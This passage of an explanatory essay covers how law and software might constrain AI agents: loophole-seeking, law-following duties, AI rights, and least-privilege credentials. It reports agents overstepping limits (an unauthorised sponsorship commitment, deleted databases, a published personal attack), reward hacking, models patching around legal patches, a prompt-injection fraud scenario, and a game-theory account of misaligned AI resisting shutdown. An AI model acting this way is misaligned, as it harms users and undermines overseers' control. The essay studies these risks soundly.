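Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the historical settings. The airline setting produced 65 distinct loopholes and 54 patches, and a drug patent setting produced 64 and 58. Many patches prohibited the visible form of a trick but not the underlying method, so later plans used the same method in language that complied with the patch.

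The same thing has happened with US drug patent law. A drug company that sues a generic rival over a patent can delay approval of the rival's product for 30 months. Companies used to list more patents and sue again for more delays, until Congress in 2003 allowed only one delay per generic application. Some companies also paid rivals to stay out of the market, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such deals could be challenged under competition law. The model's run led to patches against these two tactics in the same order. Later patches covered tactics that Congress has discussed but not prohibited, such as moving patients to a slightly altered drug before the old patent expires.

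Patching made the loopholes less profitable. In the airline setting, no later round beat the first round's best score. In four of the five settings, no plan passed in the final round, though a single round is a small sample. A regulator might reasonably count that as success, even if the search for loopholes continued.

The simulation also lacked much of what restrains people, such as auditors who ask for documents, airlines that close accounts, and judges who can reject a plan that obeys only the words of a rule. Making the penalties twenty times larger delayed the model's first loophole but barely changed how many it found. Those penalties were only deductions from a score that another language model calculated. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence of how loophole-seeking can arise, and don't claim to measure economic damage.

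The tests didn't include the strongest commercial models either. Four other open models found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes, and the best of them had only four billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. Finding about half of these loopholes therefore already takes little computing power, and the best current agents are presumably much better at it.

### Tighter rules and broader standards

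Legislators can respond to loopholes by drafting more precisely. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its restricted A100 chip with connections just slow enough to be legal. The government closed that gap a year later. Tighter drafting works, but designers can try to stay just below each new threshold.

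Lawmakers can also write standards, which leave more for a court to decide afterwards. "Drive no faster than 30 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a woman wanted to take valuable shares out of her company without paying the tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it six days after setting it up. Her plan followed the wording of the law on corporate reorganisations, but the US Supreme Court ruled that she owed the tax because the plan had no business purpose and wasn't what Congress meant by a reorganisation.

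Some countries have turned this approach into a general anti-avoidance rule. Britain's, enacted in 2013, cancels the tax benefit of an arrangement that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". This wording protects taxpayers, because an arrangement survives if reasonable people could disagree about whether it was reasonable. A court considers whether the result fits the policy behind the tax law and whether the steps were contrived. Before applying the rule, the tax authority must consult an independent panel, which published its first opinion in 2017.

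The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules suit conduct that happens often. Suppose a detailed rule costs £1 million to write, and applying a standard instead adds £10,000 to each dispute. The rule is cheaper once the same scheme has caused more than 100 disputes. If agents devise 1,000 different schemes and each leads to three disputes, writing a rule for every scheme would cost £1 billion, whereas standards would add £30 million. Standards therefore suit agents' schemes much better, but courts that already face many AI-written filings would still have to hear 3,000 disputes.

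A standard also works only if somebody discovers the scheme. Suppose a scheme saves £1 million in tax, would certainly fail in court, and carries a penalty of 60% of the tax. If the authority examines one such scheme in twenty, a user keeps £1 million nineteen times and loses £600,000 once, for an average gain of £920,000. The authority would have to examine 62.5% of the schemes to bring that average to zero. For this reason, Britain has required promoters to report certain schemes since 2004, and the United States keeps a public list of abusive ones. But these duties fall mainly on firms that sell schemes to many clients, and an agent may devise one for a single user.

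### Whether AI helps regulators or the regulated

Schneier thinks regulators will eventually have the advantage. A legislator, a newspaper or a campaign group could use AI to look for loopholes in a bill before it became law, the way software companies now check their code. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), he cites Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and then fixed them. Blair-Stanek and his co-authors likewise intend their work for tax agencies. They shared all 36 strategies with researchers at the US tax authority but published only five.

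Legislatures have other advantages that no taxpayer has. They can require disclosure, ban an activity except under licence, or take an extra six months to test a bill.

On the other side, nobody tested the laws already in force in this way. A company can also study a published statute for as long as it likes and act in private on what it finds, and one good loophole may be enough. Schneier is confident that major investment banks are already using AI to search tax codes. He notes that a software company can fix a flaw in days, while a country usually takes years to amend its tax code, and lobbyists resist the changes. His example is the American "carried interest" rule, which lets investment managers pay a lower tax rate on much of their income. Several administrations have tried and failed to close this loophole.

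Carried interest is also a problem for Schneier's optimism, because everyone in Congress already knows about it, and having AI show legislators a loophole doesn't make them want to close it. For the next few years, AI will probably help the regulated more than the regulators, particularly under old laws. Regulators could do better under new laws if they get good models and the legislature acts on what they find.

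Cheap agents might even help get loopholes closed. A loophole that only rich people can afford to use costs the government a limited amount, and few voters notice it. If every shopkeeper's agent used it, the losses might force the legislature to act.

Kolt notes that corporations and governments have had superhuman abilities for centuries, and that the law's record of controlling them is mixed. But corporations depend on employees, who get tired, worry about their reputations and sometimes talk to journalists, while an AI agent searching the tax code has none of these restraints.

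### Adding the law's purpose to the limit

A drafter could change the limit so that an agent may do only what is lawful and within the law's purpose. Anthropic's airline test offers some support for this. When the policy's stated purpose was to prevent any route to a change, not just direct changes, the model stopped using the loopholes.

But an airline can easily say what its policy is for, whereas hundreds of legislators may vote for a statute for different reasons, and some may want the loophole. People are also entitled to benefit from the wording of a law. A tenant may defeat an eviction because her landlord made a mistake in the notice, even if she understood the notice. An agent that had to serve the law's purpose might refuse to raise that defence, although she could raise it herself and a landlord with a solicitor would use every technicality available. Her agent would then have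 less power than an ordinary person.

Somebody would also have to decide what each law's purpose was. Present evidence suggests the agent is a poor choice. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review the loopholes it had found, it identified only 37% of them as exploitative and was especially bad at spotting procedural ones. If the developer decided, a private company would be interpreting the law for millions of people. A court has the authority to decide, but usually does so years after the event.

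A narrower change would define "lawful" more strictly. Blair-Stanek and colleagues call a strategy correct if it would survive in court, and merely viable if it has enough legal support to avoid a penalty. Many tax strategies are viable but incorrect, and the people who use them hope nobody checks. An agent should act only on a strategy that a court would probably uphold after considering any anti-avoidance rule. It should tell its user when the law is doubtful, and the law should require the user to report any new tax scheme to the authorities.

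The tenant could still use her defence under this version. The investor's agent would have to ask whether a court would treat the investor as the real owner of the fourth newspaper, since she paid for all of it and chooses its editor. If the statute had no provision against disguised ownership and courts read it literally, the purchase would go ahead, and the legislature would have to amend the statute.

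## Why the same powers do not bring the same restraints

A human lawyer who thought the plan was lawful might still have refused to get the investor her fourth newspaper because he was worried about his professional body, was too busy, or thought the plan was wrong. He might also have tried and failed to persuade the cousin. The law can allow people to do a good deal because so many other things restrain them.

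These restraints matter even more when the order is illegal. Suppose the manager of a loan company tells a clerk to send late payers letters that look like court papers. Sending such letters is an offence in England. The ordinary-person limit forbids an agent to send them, just as the criminal law forbids the clerk, but whatever makes the clerk comply may not have the same effect on software.

### What would stop the clerk

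The clerk could end up in court himself, and he would probably lose his job. A court can't fine software that has no money, or lock it up. It could order someone to disable the agent, retrain it or keep it out of debt collection. But a capable agent is difficult to switch off, and Kolt points out that developers have little reason to build in sanctions that would cost them business.

The company can still be punished. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the Californian statute AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy alone as a defence. The fear of punishment therefore falls on people who may not know what the letters look like, rather than on the person who sends them.

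Reputation also restrains an agent less than it restrains a person. Yao describes a volunteer software maintainer who turned down an agent's code in early 2026. The agent reportedly responded by writing and publishing a personal attack that its operator had not read. A human programmer who did this under her own name would find other maintainers less willing to look at her code. An agent can start again under a new name, and its operator's reputation suffers only if people find out who the operator is.

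Agents don't get tired, so they skip some of the useful pauses that people have to take. In another of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to paying 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. A human assistant would have had to sleep too, and might have mentioned the sponsorship to him in the morning before agreeing to it.

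A clerk told to send a letter may picture the old woman who will open it, and refuse. Developers can train agents to refuse too, and a well-trained agent may do so more reliably than a clerk who needs the wages. But the clerk's manager did not form the clerk's conscience, whereas a company that can retrain its agent can remove any scruples that get in its way.

Finally, the manager needs somebody to send the letters, and everyone he asks can refuse or go to the police. Agents remove much of that need. *Law-Following AI* points out that an "AI henchman" has no selfish reason to testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, and that its memory may be erasable. Losing this restraint, which no constitution had to create, is much more serious in government, because a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants to go along with the plan.

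### The bad man and the driver at the red light

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes told law students that if they wanted to know the law and nothing else, they should look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man cares only about what will happen to him. Holmes was explaining how to predict what courts do, not recommending the attitude. *Law-Following AI* uses the bad man as a model of the henchman, except that the henchman worries about its principal's punishment instead of its own.

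Suppose the fake court letters would bring in £40,000 and the penalty is £200,000. A bad man sends them if the chance of being caught is below 20%. With a clerk who might confess, the chance is perhaps 30%, so the expected penalty is £60,000 and the letters aren't worth sending. If an agent that wipes its records cuts the chance to 5%, the expected penalty falls to £10,000 and the company can expect to gain £30,000, even though the law and the penalty are the same.

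The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought Holmes had overlooked what Hart called the internal point of view, which many people take when they use legal rules as standards for judging their own and other people's conduct. A driver with this view stops at a red light on an empty road because the light is red, not because she has worked out the chance of a fine, and she would criticise a driver who didn't stop. She needn't think the rule is a good one.

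An agent with this attitude would obey the law even when nobody was watching. Kolt adds that it might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording, which would help with schemes like the investor's. But Kolt doubts that developers can yet produce such an agent, or distinguish it from one that only behaves well in tests, since AI agents often find ways to score well without doing what the test was for. *Law-Following AI* proposes a weaker standard, under which developers should make an agent act like someone who accepts the law as binding, whatever its mental state, if it has one. This avoids a philosophical dispute about mental states, but developers still have to find out how the agent behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

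Threatening the agent itself works only if the agent expects to be better off obeying. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* why it may not. They consider future systems that can make long-term plans and are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals people don't want. Under present law, the developer owns such a system and may delete it. If the system shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner has a strong reason to replace it. A system that can work this out expects to be deleted whether or not it behaves, so threatening to delete it gives it no reason to obey.

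A loyal AI henchman is hard to threaten for a different reason. It may have no interests of its own, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that it might "fear" disloyalty more than anything a court could do to it.

### Agents that refuse orders

If punishment won't reliably deter an AI agent, the alternative is to build one that refuses unlawful instructions. A human agent has never had a duty to obey such instructions from his principal. *Law-Following AI* argues that agency law could rely on this rule because it assumed that the agent was personally answerable. Software isn't, so the restraint has to be built into it.

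There is some precedent for this in how the law treats companies, which can't go to prison either. American states grant charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law, and a director who deliberately makes a company break the law violates a duty to the company. The comparison is imperfect because these rules work largely by deterring or removing people.

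O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan concentrate on government, where lawsuits after the event are least useful because officials and states have broad immunities. They imagine tax agents that select the ruling party's opponents for audit and leave no record of that decision, so the victims have no evidence to show a court. They propose that Congress fund government AI agents only if the agents follow the law. Before using an agent, a department would have to prove, by a specified test, that the agent refuses illegal orders.

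The ordinary-person limit would stop agents from choosing whom to audit. *Law-Following AI* considers a ban on government agents but is sceptical, because agents could improve public services, governments may need trustworthy AI to supervise other AI, and rival states may use such agents anyway. These are reasons to use agents for government work, but not necessarily to let them exercise the government's coercive powers. Some governments will give agents those powers anyway, and in that case an agent that refuses illegal orders is far better than one that doesn't.

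O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan have no firm view about private agents, since the police and the courts can deal with most private henchmen. The limit is stricter about these agents, since it would require the loan company's agent to refuse to send the letters. Leaving the choice to customers would be risky, because every refusal denies somebody something he wanted, and some people would pay for an agent that never refuses.

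The duty to refuse has two weaknesses that matter most in government: somebody has to decide which orders are illegal, and a president who gives an illegal order will usually have a lawyer who says it is legal. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list as an open question whether requiring agents to follow the law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret it for the executive branch. If an agent must accept the president's interpretation, it will refuse few important orders. If it relies on its own, the developer that trained it gains influence over how the country is run. The safest arrangement would be for the agent to refer doubtful orders to a court and do nothing until the court answers, though this wouldn't suit an emergency.

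The other weakness is that conscience goes further than the law. Soldiers sometimes refuse orders that are lawful but cruel, and a debt clerk may quietly give a widow another two weeks to pay. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that agents probably need some moral training beyond the law, but they don't want to rely heavily on it because a developer's moral views, unlike laws, don't come from people the voters chose. This is a good reason for caution, but an agent that only follows the law is a weaker check than a reluctant army on a government with a compliant parliament.

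### As if human, or with duties of its own

An AI agent that sends fake court letters currently breaks no law, because the law places duties on persons and software is not a person. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say that telling AI to follow the law is, for now, like telling cows to follow it. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) compares two solutions.

The first solution, which he calls fictive, is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. California's SB 53 already uses this test for four crimes. The approach requires no new legal category, and it resembles how people can still call a king's acts lawful or unlawful when he is immune from prosecution. The second solution, the actual approach, is to place legal duties on the agent itself. *Law-Following AI* uses the term "legal actor" for an entity that has duties but not necessarily rights.

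O'Keefe's main argument for actual duties is that the comparison with a human may fail. Agents may soon copy themselves, talk to hundreds of people at once, erase their own memories and predict almost perfectly what their copies will do. For example, two petrol stations on the same road might use copies of one model to set their prices. American competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices, but generally lets each raise its own in the hope that the other will follow. A human manager can only guess what a rival will do, but each copy would know what the other would choose, so the two could settle on the same high price without communicating. No human could coordinate this way, so it is hard to say what offence a human who did so would have committed.

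The as-if test also fails for rules that apply only to software, such as a ban on an agent copying itself without permission. A human can't break that rule, so imagining a human in the agent's place doesn't show whether the agent broke it.

His other argument concerns compensation. An employer has to pay for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one, and software with no duties can't commit one. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of an American prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner couldn't sue it, because the statute covers only a "person". The medical staff believed the note,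 and some states can't be sued at all. The prisoner might try suing the agent's developer, but he would have lost his most straightforward claim.

Actual duties alone wouldn't compensate the person harmed, because the agent has no money. A legislature would also have to make the state pay when its agent breached a duty, and it could do that under the as-if test too, as O'Keefe admits. The main reason for actual duties is therefore that courts could develop sensible rules for acts no human can perform. Such rules will soon be urgent for an agent that coordinates with a thousand copies of itself, though they aren't for one that writes letters.

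*Law-Following AI* acknowledges that the main precedent for laws that impose duties on people while denying them rights is slavery, which it rejects as a model for anything. The paper takes no position on whether AI agents should have rights, but raises the question of whether a society that relied on such agents could deny them rights indefinitely.

### Looking to the people behind the system

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin regard AI programs as technologies and think the people who design, deploy and use them should be responsible under the law. They worry because many legal rules depend on intention. In the United States, a politician who sues for libel must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a chatbot invents a story that a senator took a bribe, and a chatbot can't know or ignore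 anything, the company behind it may escape liability.

They propose applying objective standards, which courts already use widely. A court can presume that people intend the foreseeable results of what they do, or require them to take reasonable care whatever they intended. Courts would then treat the invented bribe like a defective product, and the company would have to take sensible precautions, such as filtering the chatbot's output. In copyright cases, a developer that had done enough to reduce copying could rely on the "fair use" defence, and courts would no longer have to compare each output with each original.

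*Law-Following AI* argues that courts may be able to establish what an AI agent intends, since they already infer people's intentions from conduct. They could also examine the agent's instructions, its training and any reasoning it wrote before a decision, though that reasoning isn't always a faithful record. If all this failed, a legislature could write offences for agents with no mental element, so that making a false statement to obtain money would be an offence whatever the agent "knew". *Law-Following AI* answers the objection that an agent is only a tool by comparing it to a knife. We blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could tell that it was about to kill someone and retract its blade, we would reasonably require it to.

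Ayres and Balkin's approach is enough for the loan company. The company has money, a licence and an address, so a large fine will make it check its agent's letters, and the approach does not let it blame the software. But the approach requires someone the law can reach. It helps little when the principal is a state with immunity, and not at all when the operator is anonymous or abroad. In those cases it matters a great deal whether the agent itself would refuse. A legislature can combine human liability with duties on agents, and *Law-Following AI* presents those duties as an addition to human liability.

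### Giving an agent something to lose

All of these proposals leave the agent with nothing of its own. Salib and Goldstein think this is the danger, at least for misaligned systems that have some chance of overcoming human control but are not certain to succeed. They treat humanity and the AI system as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting the system down or retraining it counts as an attack, because it stops the system from pursuing its goals.

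| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which only the order of the numbers matters. If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. Humans do better by attacking in either case, and so does the AI, because it faces the same payoffs. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked.

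Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be switched off wouldn't solve the problem. Anything the AI gained from such a right would be a loss to its owner, so the AI would expect people to withdraw the right when it became inconvenient. The two sides also couldn't sign a treaty and rely on the courts to enforce it, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack.

They propose instead giving AIs ordinary private-law rights, much like those of companies, to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. People could then offer an AI computing power for its own projects in return for, say, a cure for a cancer. Each side gets something it values more than what it gives up, and can expect more such bargains as long as neither attacks.

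Suppose this trade is worth T to each side if both keep the peace. Each then gets 3,000 + T from mutual peace, which becomes stable once T exceeds 2,000. Both sides might still attack, because a player that expects an attack should attack first. If p is the chance that the other side keeps the peace, a player can expect (3,000 + T)p from keeping the peace and 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p) from attacking. With T at 2,500, keeping the peace is better only if p is above two thirds. With T at 7,000, p need only be above one sixth. So the more the two sides gain from trade, the less they have to trust each other, and Salib and Goldstein think that a law granting the rights would itself help by showing that humans meant to cooperate.

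The rights would also make punishment possible. An AI that owned a million pounds' worth of computing time could lose it in a lawsuit, so courts would then have something to threaten it with. This is the best argument for the proposal, because it doesn't require anyone to believe that the AI has feelings or deserves anything.

### What the rights might buy

An AI that can own property can also get rich. In the lawful growth that 80,000 Hours describes, the money belongs to a person or company that a court can reach, but under Salib and Goldstein's scheme it could belong to the AI. They take this objection seriously, and reply that if the rights change an AI's choices at all, they expect them to make it more peaceful.

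They would also refuse AI systems some rights that people have. A right to reproduce would let a system copy itself until its copies vastly outnumbered people, and a right to improve itself could quickly upset the balance of power. A right to privacy would let it hide new abilities from the humans who had to judge the danger. They make no strong prediction about whether votes and other political rights would help.

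These exclusions help, but the peace still depends on T staying high, so people must continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be profitable to hire someone less productive than oneself. Suppose an AI can do in a minute the bookkeeping that takes a human a day, but could earn £100 by spending that minute on drug research. It gains by paying a human £80 to do the books. If computing becomes so plentiful that the minute is worth only £1, the AI will pay less than £1 for the human's day of work, so trade is still possible but worth very little to either side.

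Salib and Goldstein concede that the rights will do little good once humans no longer have a comparative advantage. By then an AI might have spent years accumulating property, and an attack might be much more likely to succeed. Their scheme could still provide valuable time, but a legislature would need another protection, such as a cap on what AI systems may own, before that time ran out.

Other writers disagree about how far AI rights should go. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that courts could balance an AI's rights against people's, as they already balance free speech against laws on hate speech. It notes that an AI can be offline for a while without permanent harm, so safety may rarely conflict with the AI's rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give an AI inalienable ownership of the computing resources it needs and of its weights, the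 numbers that make up the trained model. It argues that a superintelligent AI would stay loyal after that mainly because the law would also protect AIs from one another. This might persuade one of several evenly matched systems, but a system much stronger than the rest would need little protection.

Any of these schemes would differ from the ordinary-person limit. When an agent buys a kettle for its user, it uses her power to make a contract, and the kettle is hers. An AI with rights of its own could buy the kettle for itself, or turn down the errand because somebody else paid better. The this-user reading would not apply to it, since it would have no user whose powers could set the limit. Its powers to buy, sell and sue would be ordinary, but it could use them in ways that no human wanted.

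For agents that work on other people's affairs, the better arrangement is borrowed powers, together with liable principals and a duty to refuse illegal orders. This arrangement fails for capable systems that pursue their own goals regardless of what their makers intended, and Salib and Goldstein's case is about those systems. They warn that legal change is too slow to put off until such systems exist. But it would also be hard to undo. If a legislature granted the rights and later revoked them, the revocation would look to the AI much like the attack in the table.

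## Building the limit into software and training

An AI agent that uses its principal's powers has to show that it may use them. In software, it sends a credential, a string of characters, with each request, and the service checks what the credential allows. A developer can also train the agent not to make certain requests. Training can cover acts that no service checks, but it is far less reliable.

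### How a bank lends out a customer's authority

Suppose a retired nurse asks her agent to pay an £85 gas bill from an online bank account that also lets her take out loans and close her pension. Many online services would handle this with OAuth, a standard for lending access without sharing a password. She signs in to the bank, which shows her the permissions the agent has requested. If she agrees, the bank issues a token, a credential that identifies her account and the agent, lists the permitted acts and expires after a set time. The agent sends the token with each request. The bank checks the request against the token, carries it out or refuses it, and logs the result. She can cancel the token at any time without changing her password.

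The token should list very few acts. Let U be the acts the user may do, T the acts the task needs, and S the acts the service accepts from software. The agent should have only the acts that belong to all three sets:

A = U ∩ T ∩ S

| Act | User may do it (U) | Task needs it (T) | Bank accepts it from an agent (S) | Agent may do it (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the account holds £85 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
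| Pay the gas company £85 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approve the gas company as a new payee | Yes | Yes, the first time | No | No |
| Read last year's statements | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Take out a loan | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Close the pension | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pay from her son's account if hers is short | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |

On the this-user reading, the ordinary-person limit is U. It would exclude only the payment from her son's account, because an adult may generally borrow money and close her own pension. T is roughly what agency law calls actual authority, and S includes rules like Amazon's about shopping agents. A good credential is therefore at least as strict as the limit, and usually much stricter.

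T is the hard one to get right, because somebody has to turn "pay the gas bill" into a list of permissions. If the agent writes the list after reading the bill, a fraudster who wrote the bill can influence the list. The bank, or the software on the nurse's phone, should set T from her instruction before the agent opens anything from a stranger. The token might then allow one payment of up to £100 to her gas company by Friday.

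Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, argue that websites now need to check which agent is acting, who authorised it, for what and for how long, and whether that person can withdraw the permission, not just whether a user has signed in. Some standards already deal with parts of this. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, bases its permissions on OAuth, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies find each other and work together. Komaitis and Chowdhury worry that such standards will be technically compatible but lack a shared model of who is accountable.

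### Programs that act for the wrong person

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident at a company that rented out time on its computers. One of its programs, a compiler, had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The company kept its billing records in the same folder. Customers could tell the compiler where to save some of its output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote over the bills. Nothing in the system recorded whose purpose the compiler was serving. Hardy called it a "confused deputy".

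Prompt injection, the danger that Amazon raised about Comet, can turn an AI agent into a confused deputy. Suppose a fraudster emails the nurse a fake gas bill containing hidden instructions for the agent to borrow £10,000 and send it abroad. If the agent has all her permissions, the bank receives a valid request from her account and may well pay. If the agent has only the narrow token, the bank refuses, and the most the fraudster can do is make her overpay the gas company by £15.

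The blog post *AI Agents Security* recommended giving a shopping agent the same privileges as the customer. That may be tolerable inside one shop, but it gets riskier with every account the agent can reach. The programmer Simon Willison warns against combining private information, text from strangers and a way of sending information out, because a hijacked agent with all three can leak secrets without exceeding any single permission. An agent with access to all of a person's accounts has all three.

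### Handing work to other agents

The nurse's agent may pass the bill to a subagent that specialises in reading scanned documents. The subagent needs access to that one document but doesn't need to pay anybody. In general, if an agent with rights R hands over a task that needs rights T′, the subagent should get no more than R ∩ T′. Then no agent in the chain, however long it becomes, can do anything that the nurse's original token didn't allow.

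Suppose five agents work on the bill and each has an independent 1% chance of being hijacked. If all five carry the payment token, the chance that a hijacked agent can pay somebody is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If only one carries it, the chance is 1%.

In 2014 researchers at Google described "macaroons", tokens to which any holder can add restrictions that nobody can remove. The agent could add "this document only, for the next five minutes" and pass the token on without asking the bank for a new one. Spending limits need more care, because if the agent copies a £100 allowance to three subagents, they could spend £300 between them. To prevent this, the bank must count every payment against the original £100, much as GitHub counts an agent's requests against its user.

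Long chains also make it hard to work out what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers, and the companies that deploy agents, keep activity logs and details of the tools each agent used, and give them to investigators on request. If five agents handle a bill and one misreads it, a log of the final payment alone wouldn't show which agent made the mistake.

### Whether interfaces work better than threats

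Desai and Riedl prefer software controls to legal penalties because a language model only produces text. It can act on the world only if some other program treats that text as a request. Programs accept requests through an interface, usually called an API, that specifies what a caller may ask for and what it must supply. To buy something, an agent needs the shop's interface to accept the order and the bank's to accept the payment.

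Desai and Riedl imagine a historian, Marla, who tells her agent to buy anything on an obscure theory of evolution and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have raised their prices in response to each other until the cheapest copy of a rare book costs $24 million. This happened on Amazon in 2011 to a book about flies. The agent orders the book, the card company refuses the payment, and the agent reports that it couldn't buy it. A human assistant might have held back for fear of being sacked or sued, but the card company's refusal stops the purchase whatever the agent's motives are. For smaller sums, Marla can ask her bank to alert her to any payment over $250, and can dispute the charge later. They add that shops and banks would soon stop dealing with a company whose agents caused too many refunds.

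The argument is convincing about the $24 million book but less convincing about a $4,000 one, since a card limit caps the amount spent without checking whether the price is reasonable. An interface also blocks only what somebody thought to block. Desai and Riedl cite the case of a security researcher at Meta whose agent deleted her emails despite her instructions about archiving them. If an email service lets its user delete messages, there is no obvious reason for it to block the same request from her agent.

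Some experimental evidence supports them too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that scored the work. Simple changes to the environment cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed just as many tasks as before.

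### The case for giving agents far less than a person has

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says every program should have only the access its job requires. They wanted to limit the damage from accidents as well as attacks. In July 2026 developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and whole databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database. A model that could read those databases but not delete from them would have done much less harm, whatever caused the mistake.

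Least privilege also makes up for some of the restraints an agent lacks. A bank can let the nurse close her pension because she will probably talk to her daughter first, so an agent that won't have that conversation arguably needs a narrower permission to be equally safe.

A developer can limit an agent's independence as well as its access. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, each defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help, while an observer mostly watches. The same model can work at any of these levels. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all night unsupervised has little access and a lot of autonomy, while a powerful agent that asks before every step has a lot of access and little autonomy.

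*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring how rigid a model's preferences are, how far it proceeds without supervision and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks. Developers would adjust each trait by changing the model's internal activity. Regulators could set an absolute ceiling for all agents and lower maximums for sensitive work, so a hospital could use a very intelligent agent with low persistence. Boddy and Joseph had not yet tested the idea across different agents and kinds of work, so for now a regulator couldn't base a law on it.

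Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face made the most sweeping case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risks to people grow as a user gives up more control, and they object above all to systems that can write and run their own code without limits that people set beforehand. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People caught the error by comparing the alarm with other warning systems, but a fully autonomous system might not have paused to check. Mitchell and her colleagues don't object to agents that leave people in control.

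The missile example is persuasive about acts that nobody can reverse, but much less so about an agent that pays gas bills, because a bank can usually recover £15 from a gas company.

### What tight limits cost

Tight limits can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described CaMeL, a system that plans an agent's actions from the user's request alone, so that text from strangers can't change which actions the agent takes. It completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent with no such defence. For a bank, the added security is worth the loss of seven percentage points, but a user whose task the agent could no longer complete would have to do it herself.

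Approval requests take up the user's attention. Suppose an agent takes 240 steps a day and its user spends ten seconds approving each one. She spends 40 minutes a day on approvals, and by the second week she will probably be clicking "yes" without reading. In a 2012 study of people installing Android apps, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% attended to the permissions on the screen. If the agent asked only about the four steps that she couldn't undo, she could spend a minute on each and save 36 minutes a day.

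Approvals therefore work best when they are rare, and effective limits on what an agent can reach make that possible. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining its coding agent to approved folders and websites had cut the agent's requests for permission by 84% in the company's own use. Agents should have narrow credentials by default, act freely within them, and ask a person before doing anything irreversible. For ordinary work, this addresses much of Mitchell's concern without requiring someone to watch every step.

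### What developers tell their models to do

Some acts don't go through any interface that could check them. A bank can check a payment, but no service checks whether a letter to a widow is needlessly cruel, or whether an agent is renting more servers than its user would want. Developers try to handle these cases in training, and the two best-known companies publish documents describing the behaviour they want.

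In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to act as a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would in its position. That includes following relevant laws, staying within what it has been asked and authorised to do, and taking care with any access it has been given. Anthropic also wants Claude not to seek power in unauthorised ways, to refuse power it shouldn't have, and never to help anyone seize illegitimate control of a society. Where the law permits something terrible, Anthropic hopes Claude's conscience will hold it back, as a soldier's conscience sometimes does.

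OpenAI is more specific about scope in the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec. It forbids its models to act illegally and requires a model working on its own to keep to an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers the smaller goals it may pursue, the costs and side effects it may incur, and when it must stop or check with someone. OpenAI also bars its models from pursuing computing power, data or credentials as ends in themselves, and from appointing themselves enforcers of the law.

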